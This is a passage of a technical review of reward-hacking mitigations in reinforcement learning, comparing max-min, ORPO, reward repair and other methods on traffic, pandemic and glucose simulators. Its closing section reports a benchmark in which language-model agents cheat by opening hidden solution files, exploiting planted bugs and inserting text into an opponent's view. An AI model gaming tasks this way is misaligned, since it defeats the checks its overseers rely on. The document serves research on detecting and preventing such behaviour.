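The set can contain strange rewards that no designer would intend, and a policy that guards against all of them may be too cautious. Liu and colleagues therefore also offer a linear variant, which assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features:

$$R(s,a) = \theta_1\phi_1(s,a) + \theta_2\phi_2(s,a) + \cdots \qquad \text{with every } \theta_i \ge 0$$

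In the traffic simulator, the features are speed, acceleration and headway. The designer knows the features but not their weights, so the worst reward is the worst set of weights. The same conditions on mean, variance and correlation apply.

To find those weights, the algorithm first "whitens" the features, replacing them with combinations that are uncorrelated and equally variable under the reference policy. Each weight then has a formula that depends on three shared multipliers, which a numerical solver finds. For this to work, the reference policy's behaviour must vary enough for the features to be distinguishable.

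The worst-case weights are meant to show the designer where a policy is vulnerable. A large weight on headway, for instance, would mean the policy does badly if headway matters more than it does in the proxy. But the published weights for traffic are contradictory. While the linear policy trains, acceleration has the largest weight, at times near 2, and headway's weight ends near zero. In the results for the finished policy, headway has the largest weight (0.76) and acceleration the smallest (0.07). The paper describes acceleration as dominant when discussing the training curves, but headway as the most exposed feature when discussing the results.

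Whitening may explain the contradiction. For 12 of the 16 sets of weights in the results, the squares add up to within 8% of 1, which is the condition the method imposes on weights for whitened features. If the results do list the weights for whitened features, the weight labelled "headway" applies to a mixture of headway, speed and acceleration. Anyone using this method to repair a proxy should convert the weights back to the original features before interpreting them.

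The linear variant also depends on having the right features. On rewards built from the proxy's own features, its policy has a worst-case return of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. With the true reward's features, which include commute time in traffic and political cost in the pandemic, the worst-case returns fall to −0.12 and −0.17. The general max-min policy stays at −0.06 in traffic and −1.11 in the pandemic. Wrong features therefore remove the linear variant's advantage over the general policy in traffic but not in the pandemic.

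Liu and colleagues did not run the variant on glucose, where the proxy has a single feature. The only possible rescaled reward is then the proxy itself, so there is no uncertainty to guard against. The simulator has many health measures that could serve as extra features, but choosing among them takes medical knowledge, and arbitrarily chosen measures might correlate poorly with the patient's health.

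### A control with a better discriminator

The training loop is the same as ORPO's except for the objective. Besides the discriminator, it needs an estimate of $G^2$, which it gets by multiplying the average proxy rewards from two independent batches of runs. Squaring a single noisy average would overestimate $G^2$.

Liu and colleagues report that ORPO's published code trains the discriminator too little. In traffic, the discriminator's loss stays near 1.4 throughout. That is about $2\log 2$, the loss of a discriminator that outputs zero for every state-action pair and so can't distinguish the policies. With up to 200 passes over the data in each round, the loss falls below 0.2. In glucose and the pandemic, longer training helped little, so they stopped it early. With the extra training, a full glucose run takes 37 hours instead of 7 on one graphics card.

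A better discriminator could improve results under either objective, so Liu and colleagues test ORPO both with its original discriminator training and with the longer training that max-min uses. They report using five random seeds for each method and starting from the reference policy in all three simulators. Max-min uses tuned $r$ values of 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic and 0.9 for glucose.

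| Worst-case return | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −19,600 | −5,310,000 | −27.5 |
| ORPO, better discriminator | −13,500 | −4,460,000 | −8.8 |
| Max-min | −268 | −63 | −1.7 |
| Linear max-min | −11,900 | −682,000 | not run |

The better discriminator accounts for 73% of max-min's gain over ORPO on glucose. In the other two simulators, it reduces ORPO's shortfall by only 31% and 16%, and switching to max-min removes nearly all of the rest.

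That change gives the penalty a new form and also makes it much stronger. Liu and colleagues write that they used ORPO's recommended settings. If these include the coefficients that worked best for Laidlaw and colleagues, ORPO's coefficient was about 0.2 in traffic and glucose and 0.02 in the pandemic, on the scale of the rescaled proxy. The max-min coefficients were 3.18 in traffic, 0.48 in glucose and 1.02 in the pandemic, or roughly 16, 2 and 50 times as large. Running ORPO with both the better discriminator and an equally strong penalty would separate the two effects, but the experiments don't include this.

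### What the worst-case return measures

Max-min trains on the worst-case return, and the table reports the same quantity for each policy at the same $r$, so Max-min should do well here. A high score shows that its optimizer worked better than ORPO's, but it doesn't show that its policy is better for drivers or patients.

The table also leaves out the reference policy, which scores zero because it has no proxy gain and no divergence from itself. Every policy in the table scores below zero, so by this measure a designer should keep the reference policy. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any trained policy improves the true return. Max-min training started from the reference policy, so it lowered the quantity it was supposed to maximize.

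The sizes of the numbers are also hard to interpret. A worst case of −5.31 million at $r = 0.7$ implies that the policy's average occupancy ratio is above a billion, even if that figure is a total over a 192-step run. The evaluation used 20 pandemic runs, or about 3,800 steps, which is far too little data to measure such a ratio. The figure comes from exponentiating the discriminator's output, which magnifies its errors.

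Comparing worst cases across values of $r$ supports this doubt. The traffic policy trained with max-min at $r = 0.3$ has a proxy gain of 3.63 and a worst case of −268. For this policy, the formula gives a worst case of about −281 at $r = 0.1$ and about −120 at $r = 0.9$, but the paper lists −2,795 and −22. The estimated occupancy ratio may vary greatly from one evaluation to the next, which could explain the mismatch.

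The score also excludes state-action pairs for which the discriminator's output is infinite, which suggests that the reference policy never visits them. Including them would make the worst case arbitrarily low. Liu and colleagues separately report the share of time spent in such pairs. In the traffic simulator, it is 0.038% for ORPO, 0.018% with the better discriminator and zero for both max-min methods, so the exclusion favours ORPO. They found no such pairs in the pandemic or glucose simulators, but warn that the discriminator may have missed them.

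The tomato grid world has few enough states to count visits directly, so it can show how much excluding unseen pairs matters. ORPO with the better discriminator has a slightly better worst case than max-min (−1.09 against −1.37), but it spends 0.0031% of its time in unseen pairs, against 0.0010% for max-min. Once those pairs are included, max-min is better only if their lowest possible reward is below about −13,500 standard deviations, so a designer would need a reason to fear rewards that low to prefer it on this basis.

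### A thousand sampled rewards

Liu and colleagues also tested the finished traffic and pandemic policies on randomly generated rewards, without using the training objective or a single value of $r$. They drew feature weights at random between 0 and 1 and kept those whose reward had a chosen correlation with the proxy under the reference policy. They scored each policy on 1,000 sets of weights at each level of correlation. The features came from the true reward, so some were absent during training.

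Max-min had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations in both simulators. The linear variant did best at correlations near 0.3 in the traffic simulator and between 0.7 and 0.9 in the pandemic simulator. ORPO varied less with the better discriminator than without it. The reference policy had the lowest average return at every correlation, although it had the highest worst-case return. As the correlation fell, the average returns moved closer together and the variance grew.

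This is better evidence than the worst-case scores, because the policies stay fixed while the correlation changes. But each of the thousand rewards is a weighted sum of the same three or four features, so a policy's average return over them equals its return under one reward with the average weights. The average at each correlation therefore compares the methods on only one reward. The variance gives some information about the spread, but neither the average nor the variance shows how a policy does under the worst of the thousand rewards.

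### Returns on the true reward

The simulators' true rewards offer a more direct comparison.

| True return | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato grid world | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 5.96 | 15.97 |
| ORPO | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 | 9.10 | 16.51 |
| ORPO, better discriminator | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 | 7.96 | not applicable |
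| Max-min | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 8.24 | 16.32 |
| Linear max-min | −675 | −9.90 | not run | not run | not run |

ORPO does best in traffic, the grid world and the language-model task. Max-min leads on glucose, but by less than the reported spread, and the linear variant leads on the pandemic simulator. The differences between methods are far smaller here than in worst-case return.

The max-min objective also adds little to the true return when ORPO uses the same discriminator. In the pandemic simulator, max-min beats the original ORPO by 1.83, and the better discriminator alone accounts for 1.78 of that. In the glucose simulator, the discriminator accounts for 1,400 points of the 1,500-point gain. In the traffic simulator, the better discriminator lowers ORPO's true return by 133, and the max-min objective recovers 49 of that.

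ORPO's pandemic policy scores below the reference policy, which counts as reward hacking. But Laidlaw and colleagues reported −11.17 for the same kind of penalty, close to max-min's −11.01, so the retrained ORPO may simply have turned out badly.

The linear variant's win in the pandemic is odd. The true reward is the proxy plus a political-cost term, so the gap between the two returns shows how much political cost a policy incurs. Max-min and ORPO with the better discriminator incur none. The original ORPO loses 2.2 points to it and the linear variant loses about 4, more than any other policy in the table, but the linear variant gains so much on infections and restrictions that it still finishes first. (Its normalized score implies a true return of −9.09 instead of −9.90, so one of the figures probably has two digits swapped. The ranking is the same either way.)

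Small differences in this table deserve little weight. In the paper's traffic results for ORPO at nine coefficients, lowering the coefficient by 4% changes the true return from −689 to −1,109, and lowering it by another 5% brings it back to −673. Such small changes should hardly affect the return, so training runs probably vary by hundreds of points. Yet the paper reports standard deviations below 3, while Laidlaw and colleagues found a spread of about 50 between seeds for ORPO in traffic. The training settings also list only one random seed, 0, so the small deviations may come from repeated tests of one trained policy rather than separate training runs.

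### Choosing $r$ without the true reward

The comparison on true reward is somewhat unfair to max-min. ORPO's recommended coefficients come from a search that used the true reward, while Liu and colleagues say they chose $r$ by worst-case return, which a designer can estimate without the true reward. Out of nine values, their chosen $r$ ranks first on true return in the pandemic and second in traffic and glucose. Finding a good $r$ this way may be the method's most useful practical result, although each candidate was scored at its own $r$, so they did not all face the same set of rewards.

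The grid world doesn't fit this rule. The chosen value there is 0.4, with a worst case of −1.37, although 0.2 had a better worst case of −0.72. The policy trained at 0.4 had the highest true return and spent the least time in unseen pairs. The paper doesn't say whether the time in unseen pairs was the reason for the choice.

A poor choice of $r$ can leave the policy worse than its reference policy. This happened at seven values in traffic, six of nine in the pandemic and six of nine on glucose. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, the failures were at 0.6 and below, where the penalty is strongest. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results at low $r$ to excessive caution. But the most cautious policy is the reference policy itself, which had a true return of −79,700 on glucose, compared with −169,300 after training at $r = 0.1$. A likelier cause is that the penalty's coefficient, about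 10 at that setting, amplifies errors in the estimated occupancy ratio until they outweigh the proxy reward.

Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate $r$, around 0.3 to 0.4, when nothing is known about the correlation. They base this on traffic and the grid world, but these values did poorly in their pandemic and glucose experiments. In the pandemic, 0.3 and 0.4 gave the two lowest true returns of the nine values, about −19.2. On glucose, both left the policy more than 30,000 points below the reference policy. They also propose, but have not tested, training a policy to minimize its largest regret over all values of $r$. Regret at each value is how far the policy falls short of the best worst-case return available there.

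In the pandemic simulator, the reference policy's true and proxy returns are both −12.01, so it apparently incurs no political cost. The two rewards then agree on everything it does, which suggests that their real correlation is 1 or very close to it. With $r = 1$, both penalties vanish, and a policy can hack the proxy only by reaching states the reference policy never visits, where neither bound applies. The value that worked best, $r = 0.7$, simply makes the penalty strong enough to keep the agent in states the reference policy visits.

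## What three simulators can and cannot show

Liu and colleagues found the flaw in ORPO's discriminator by examining code that Laidlaw and colleagues had released, and they could then retrain ORPO with a better discriminator on the same simulators. Shared test cases make such corrections possible, but they also mean that most of the evidence for several remedies comes from the same few cases.

Two papers from 2026 use the simulators for other purposes. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, 2026) asks whether a language model can replace reinforcement learning by writing the policy as a computer program, a method called PromptPO. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, a method meant to learn a reward function without running the simulator.

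### Which methods researchers have compared

The table lists six studies by the method each one tests. Polynomaly uses the traffic and pandemic simulators, and the other five studies use all three.

| Method tested | Rewards used | Compared with | Seeds | What the method needs | What the study measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomaly's detectors (2022) | Five proxies | One another | 74 trained policies | A trusted policy | AUROC and F-1 |
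| Penalties, including ORPO (2024) | One proxy per simulator | One another, no penalty, training on the true reward | 5 | A reference policy, and the true reward to pick the coefficient | Median true return |
| Reward repair (2025) | One proxy per simulator in the main tests | Penalties, rewards learned from scratch, other repairs, training on the true reward | 3 | A reference policy and preferences between runs | Mean true return, rescaled |
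| Max-min (2026) | One proxy per simulator | ORPO with two levels of discriminator training | 5 reported | A reference policy and a value of $r$ | Worst-case return and true return |
| PromptPO (2026) | One reward per simulator, not identified as proxy or true | PPO | 3 | The reward function's code | Return on the reward it optimizes |
| EARS (2026) | Two rewards per simulator, each treated as true | Rewards that a language model writes directly, rewards learned from real runs | 3 or 5 | Preferences or a written description of the goal | Agreement in ranking runs |

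Scores within one row are comparable because the methods ran under the same configuration. The rows include three comparisons between kinds of remedy: penalties on actions with penalties on occupancy, ORPO with max-min, and penalties with reward repair. No study in the table compares max-min with reward repair or with a penalty on actions, and none tests Polynomaly's detectors on policies trained with a penalty.

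The 2024 study and the max-min study both include ORPO, but a return from one paper has no clear meaning on the other's scale. The two papers' traffic returns for ORPO (−1,150 and −666) and for the reference policy (−2,280 and −1,004) don't differ by a common amount or a common factor.

The reward-repair study covers the widest range of methods. Reward repair adds a correction to the proxy reward. In each round, a simulated judge compares runs of the current policy with runs of the reference policy, and a neural network learns the correction from these judgments. The training loss discourages corrections to pairs that the proxy already ranked correctly. Where the proxy ranked a pair incorrectly, the loss favours lowering the worse run's reward over raising the better run's.

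Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that reward repair matches or beats every rival in final performance. In the pandemic, glucose and tomato tests, its lead over each rival is statistically significant in at least one round. In traffic it isn't, and in the early traffic rounds reward repair only matches a reward learned from scratch. Each method has only three runs, so even if two methods are equally good, there is a 1 in 20 chance that all three runs of one will beat all three of the other. A smaller p-value therefore depends on assumptions about how returns vary between runs, and checking many rounds gives each comparison several chances to reach significance.

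The plain penalty in that study uses no preferences, so part of reward repair's advantage over it comes from extra information about the true reward. Two other methods combine a penalty with preferences, which makes them a fairer comparison, and reward repair did at least as well as both.

### What a known true reward makes visible

On all three simulators, an agent without a safeguard reliably hacks the proxy, and researchers can measure how badly because the true reward is known. The runs are also long enough for small changes in action to add up to large changes in occupancy, which can't happen when a language model gives a single response. Laidlaw and colleagues relied on all these properties when they compared six penalties, which apply either KL or chi-squared divergence to actions, states or state-action pairs.

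The table converts their returns into shares of the available improvement. A penalty scores 0% if the resulting policy does as well as the reference policy and 100% if it does as well as a policy trained on the true reward. Each figure uses the coefficient with the best true return, which a designer could not identify in practice.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, KL | 70% | 1% | −3% |
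| Actions, chi-squared | 73% | 0% | −8% |
| States, KL | 70% | 21% | 49% |
| States, chi-squared | 7% | 16% | 61% |
| State-action pairs, KL | 76% | 6% | 81% |
| State-action pairs, chi-squared | 84% | 11% | 86% |

In the glucose simulator, penalties on actions leave the policy slightly worse than the reference policy, while penalties on state-action pairs gain more than four fifths of the available improvement. In the traffic simulator, penalties on actions do almost as well as the best penalty. In the pandemic simulator, no penalty gains more than about a fifth of the available improvement.

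These figures come from medians over five seeds, which can hide up to two failed runs. In traffic, the KL penalty on states has a respectable median of −1,340 but a standard deviation of 22,600. Four runs near the median and one that hacked as badly as an agent without a penalty (about −57,000) would produce almost exactly that spread. If so, one of the five training runs ended in a policy that blocks the ramp.

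### Three simulators as a sample

Suppose one method beats another in all three simulators. If the two were equally good and the result in each simulator were a coin flip, the first method would win all three with probability 1/8. The chance that either method wins all three is 1/4. The first method would need to win five out of five to bring the first probability below 5%.

This calculation is a sign test, which counts simulators and ignores seeds because more seeds only make the result on each simulator more certain. On glucose, the chi-squared penalty on state-action pairs has a median return of −47,600 with a standard deviation of 600, and the KL penalty on actions has −73,400 with 8,300. More seeds would hardly change which penalty does better there, and no number of glucose runs can show what would happen in a fourth simulator. A method that wins in only 37% of environments would still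 win in all three about 5% of the time if the three were chosen at random.

The comparison of penalties also favors occupancy, because four of the six penalties act on it. An occupancy penalty came first in all three simulators, but if all six penalties were equally good, this would still happen with probability $(2/3)^3$, or about 30%. Comparing penalties that use the same divergence gives stronger evidence for occupancy. With either divergence, the penalty on state-action pairs beats the penalty on actions in all three simulators.

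The case for chi-squared over KL is weaker. On state-action pairs, chi-squared does better in all three simulators. On states alone it does better only in glucose, and on actions alone only in traffic. That is five of nine comparisons, although the theory gives a reason to care most about the three on state-action pairs.

Three environments also can't show which of their features makes a method work. With chi-squared, moving the penalty from actions to state-action pairs gained 93 percentage points on glucose but only 12 in the pandemic and 10 in traffic. An obvious explanation is that glucose has much longer runs (5,760 steps, compared with 192 for the pandemic and 300 for traffic). But glucose is also the only simulator where the agent sets a single continuous number, and the only one where Liu and colleagues list a single feature for each reward. Any feature that sets glucose apart could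 explain its larger gain equally well.

Results from the tomato grid world suggest that run length is not the whole explanation. A run lasts just 100 steps in the version that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe, yet in Laidlaw and colleagues' results, the same change of penalty gained 109 points on the same scale. A direct test would vary run length within one simulator and keep everything else the same.

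### One proxy each

The standard proxies for the three simulators are all examples of ontological error. Liu and colleagues write that the environments cover misweighting, ontological and scope errors, which was true of the 2022 study. Testing on only one type of error could affect which remedy looks best, because the remedies rest on different assumptions about what is wrong with the proxy.

Linear max-min assumes that only the weights of the features are unknown. This holds exactly for a misweighted proxy, but not for the standard traffic and pandemic proxies, because each leaves out a feature of the true reward. Testing the method only on these two proxies could therefore understate how well it does on the problem it was designed for.

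Reward repair has the opposite advantage in the pandemic simulator. Its loss suits proxies that are too optimistic, meaning that they never score a step below its true reward. A proxy that only omits a cost is always optimistic. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues address this concern by pointing out that their glucose proxy isn't optimistic, since it penalizes treatment that the true reward favours, and by testing other proxies in the remaining environments. Reward repair still performed best.

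### Tuning on the same cases

Researchers choose the settings for each new method on the same simulators they report results for. If nine settings were equally good and their measured returns differed only by chance, the best of the nine would on average look about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. Evaluating the chosen policy in separate runs removes some of this bias, but it doesn't show that the setting would suit another environment.

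The published results allow a rough test of whether a setting chosen on two simulators works on the third. On the scale of the rescaled proxy, an ORPO coefficient tuned on traffic and glucose would have been about ten times too strong for the pandemic simulator. Max-min's $r$ carries over no better, since the value chosen for traffic leaves the pandemic policy performing well below its reference policy.

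Results can also depend on how long the agents train. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained agents for longer on their repaired rewards to see whether new hacks would appear. The true return held steady or improved on the traffic and pandemic simulators but eventually fell on the glucose simulator. A comparison that stops at a fixed number of steps can therefore miss a hack that takes longer to find.

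### The same simulator with different rewards

Two studies can use the same simulator and still set the agent different tasks. The clearest example is the glucose simulator, where the rewards swapped roles after 2022. The formulas that Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill give for EARS show other examples.

The EARS traffic experiments use two target rewards. One combines speed, acceleration and headway, with the same weights that Liu and colleagues list for the proxy, and the other is average speed. Neither includes commute time, so the results are not evidence about learning the reward that other papers call true.

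The pandemic formula makes the political cost precise. Let $\rho$ be the share of the population that was infected, critically ill or dead at the previous step. When the agent tightens restrictions by one stage while $\rho$ is below 0.5%, it pays

$$10\left(\frac{0.005-\rho}{0.005}\right)^2$$

Tightening restrictions adds a political cost of 10 when there are no infections and 2.5 at $\rho = 0.25\%$. Keeping restrictions in place adds no political cost, however few people are ill. The penalty for keeping them is at most 0.1 per step, from a term that the proxy also contains. Descriptions of the pandemic hack mention both tightening early and holding restrictions for too long, but the political cost term, which the proxy omits, penalises only early tightening.

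The glucose formulas show why an agent that minimizes cost neglects the patient. Apart from an enormous penalty for death, the cost reward at each five-minute step is

$$-0.32\,u - 0.128\cdot\mathbb{1}[b<70]$$

where $u$ is the insulin dose, $b$ is blood glucose in milligrams per decilitre, and the last factor is 1 if $b$ is below 70 and 0 otherwise. The 0.128 spreads the price of ten emergency visits a year over all the steps in a year. High blood glucose costs nothing, so withholding insulin saves money and also lowers the risk of an expensive low. The health reward loses about 30 per step at a glucose level of 300, and nothing near 139. In this version it also charges 10 for each unit of insulin, a term that Liu and colleagues don't list in their true reward.

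EARS has two stages. First, two language models hold a structured conversation to design a few reward features, such as the number of critically ill people. EARS then generates artificial summaries of runs, collects preferences between them and fits weights to the features. The researchers rank 500 real runs by the learned reward and by the target reward, then compute Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. With 2,000 noisy preferences, EARS reached 0.73 in the pandemic with political cost and 0.74 on the glucose health reward. When a language model wrote the glucose health reward directly, the correlation was at most 0.27, even when the model was given a detailed description of the target.

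This measure leaves out the step where reward hacking happens, because nobody trained a policy on the learned rewards. The 500 runs come from agents training on the target reward, so they may not include what an agent would do to exploit a learned one.

### Training on the true reward as a ceiling

Laidlaw et al. and Hatgis-Kessell et al. both treat training on the true reward as an upper limit for any mitigation. This is correct only if the training finds the best policy, and in the tomato grid world it didn't. Training on the true reward reached 8.54, while training on the proxy with a chi-squared penalty reached 9.17 when the penalty acted on state-action pairs and 9.07 when it acted on states. The standard deviations are around 0.1, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

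Traffic may be another exception. All four trained policies that Liu and colleagues report have true returns between −799 and −666, better than the −930 that Laidlaw and colleagues got by training on the true reward. But the mismatch between the two papers' traffic scores makes this weak evidence.

PromptPO gives a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, Python descriptions of the observations, the actions and the reward function, but no description of how the environment responds to actions. The model first writes code that summarizes a run, then writes ten candidate policies. PromptPO tries each policy in the simulator and shows the model the best one with its score. The model writes a short assessment, which goes into the prompt for the next ten candidates along with the best policies from earlier rounds.

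Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill compared this procedure, PromptPO, with standard reinforcement learning in 19 environments, with three seeds in each. PromptPO matched or beat the best learning algorithm in 15 of them, and in 11 it was more than ten times as sample-efficient. It generally did worse on simulated robots controlled by setting the torque at each joint.

On the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators, PromptPO was compared with PPO using Laidlaw and colleagues' training settings. In traffic and glucose, PromptPO beat the best policy PPO found within the sample budget, and in the pandemic simulator it was more than 60 times as sample-efficient. The paper plots the returns but doesn't give the numbers. The winning programs are sets of simple rules that the language model refined from round to round.

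What this implies for the ceiling depends on which reward PromptPO optimized. The paper says it uses the reward function from the 2022 study, but that study has both a proxy and a true reward for each simulator, and the paper doesn't say which it means. For glucose, even "true reward" would be ambiguous, because later papers swapped which reward is the proxy and which is the true one.

If PromptPO optimized the true reward, its results show that better policies exist than the ones PPO found in those runs. If it optimized the proxy, it may have beaten PPO only by hacking more effectively, and its true return might be terrible. In that case, the result would not show how high the true return can go, though it would show that the agents in earlier studies had not found the worst hacks available.

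Even the first possibility would not quite refute the ceiling that Laidlaw and colleagues report. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill describe their reinforcement learning baselines as starting from random networks, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues start from the reference policy. Starting there could make PPO considerably stronger within the same budget. Training PPO from the reference policy and running PromptPO on the same stated true reward would settle this.

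For now, the ceiling is best read as the result of one algorithm with one training budget, so any score that uses it as 100% depends on both. If the best possible glucose return were −30,000 instead of the −43,400 that training on the true reward achieved, the best penalty's share of the available improvement would fall from 86% to 59%. The ranking of the penalties would stay the same.

PromptPO also illustrates that, with any public test suite, the language model may have seen the tasks in training. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill acknowledge that most of their environments probably appear in the model's training data. In one maze task, the model reproduced the published map from memory, so they replaced the map with a new one. A model that has read about the hack of parking cars on the ramp might avoid it or copy it for reasons unrelated to the method under test.

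### Evidence from grid worlds

Grid worlds are easy to build and small enough to count visits exactly, so they could supply the variety that the simulators lack. But the existing results are hard to combine, because the four studies that use a tomato world have at least three different starting points. Laidlaw and colleagues train their reference policy on the true reward and mix in some random actions, and Liu and colleagues' reference policy scores about the same. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a policy that waters only some of the tomatoes. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* starts with training in a version where the hack is impossible.

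The last of these, from June 2026, found that often no coefficient lets an ORPO-style objective rank the policy trained on the true reward first. Over its four grid worlds, a suitable coefficient existed in 23 of 80 cases. The researchers scored finished policies but did not train one with the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues did train with it in their tomato world, and the resulting policy beat the one trained on the true reward. Running ORPO in the four grid worlds would take little compute and would show how often the policy it trains does better than the one trained on the true reward.

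The remedy in the June 2026 paper discards certain training steps instead of adding a penalty. When a step's reward differs enough from what the agent predicted, the program makes two copies of the agent and trains one with the new step and one without it. It scores both policies with the original agent's current estimates of reward and future return. If learning from the step would lower the score, the program discards the step and restarts the run. The method needs no reference policy, but it needs some initial data without hacking, from which the agent learns what ordinary reward looks like.

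If the score is always within $\epsilon$ of a policy's true return, accepting a step can leave the policy at most $2\epsilon$ worse than rejecting it would have. The bound covers one decision at a time, so small losses could add up over many accepted steps.

The researchers tested the method with ten seeds in each of seven environments: the four grid worlds and three simulated robots with planted hacks. One robot arm earns a bonus of 50 if it stays in a small region for 15 frames. In all seven environments, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward, while the same learning algorithm without the check hacked the reward. Seven wins out of seven would happen by chance with probability 1/128, so this evidence is broader than wins on all three simulators would be. But the tests compare the method only with having no safeguard, and nobody has run it on the traffic, pandemic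 or glucose simulators.

### Training a language model

The language-model task adds to the comparison between KL and chi-squared penalties, but not to the comparison between action and occupancy penalties, because those two are the same when a model gives one response to each prompt. Laidlaw and colleagues measured a score of 16.37 for the model before reinforcement learning, 16.81 after training with a KL penalty and 16.94 after training with a chi-squared penalty.

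The KL and chi-squared penalties both prevented the collapse that occurs without a penalty. Their reported medians differ by 0.13, while the standard deviation over five seeds is 0.27 for KL and 0.07 for chi-squared. If we treat the medians as means, the difference is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The smaller spread for chi-squared may matter more to a designer who can do only one training run, but five seeds also give only a rough estimate of spread.

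In Liu and colleagues' version of the task, which starts from a score of 15.97, ORPO with chi-squared gained 0.54. This is close to the 0.57 that Laidlaw and colleagues found, so the result seems to replicate. Max-min gained 0.35, and an ensemble, which combines several reward models so that the agent can't rely on the mistakes of any one, gained 0.15. All these gains are in the larger reward model's score, not in people's judgments.

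### Benchmarks with planted hacks

Recent benchmarks for language-model agents involve different compromises. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat in 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and several negotiation games, and gives the agent a mock file system. In single-player games, a hidden file may contain the solution, or the game's visible source code may contain a bug. In two-player games, the agent can find a file with the opponent's instructions and another that lets it insert text into what the opponent reads.

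When a hack is a single action, such as opening the solution file, a program can flag it automatically, without a person or another language model to judge the run or a numerical true reward that falls when the agent cheats. In the traffic simulator, no single action is the hack. The agent may wait on the ramp for good reasons, and only the long journey times show that something has gone wrong.

Roth and colleagues tested twelve language models, running five sequences of three games for each model on each game. On average across the four kinds of hack, 17.2% of sequences contained at least one hack, with models ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

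A benchmark with only one kind of hack would miss how much a model's rate of hacking varies from one hack to another. GPT-5.4 mini never opened the solution file or touched the opponent's instructions, but it exploited the planted bugs in 40% of sequences. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of any model for exploiting the bugs, at 8%, and the highest for inserting text into the opponent's view, at 31%. If the results of training methods for the traffic agent vary as much from proxy to proxy, ranking the methods on the speed proxy alone could be badly misleading.

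The games are also easy to modify, so Roth and colleagues could change one feature at a time. They made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses and the Tower of Hanoi harder by adding disks. Most of the five models in that experiment hacked more often as difficulty rose. Varying run length alone in the same way would show whether it explains the glucose results.

Automatic detection also makes errors. An agent may open a file out of curiosity, and a weak model may trigger a bug without understanding it. Roth and colleagues argue that most of the hacking is deliberate, because models often acknowledge the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them. In ten-game sequences of Wordle, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again.

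Nobody trained the agents in these games, which is the main gap for comparing remedies. Roth and colleagues tested finished models, and the only remedy they tried was changing the instructions. Explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the hacking rate for all five models without bringing it to zero. Roth and colleagues leave training in such environments to future work, so the benchmark can't yet show how ORPO, max-min or reward repair would do on its 21 games.
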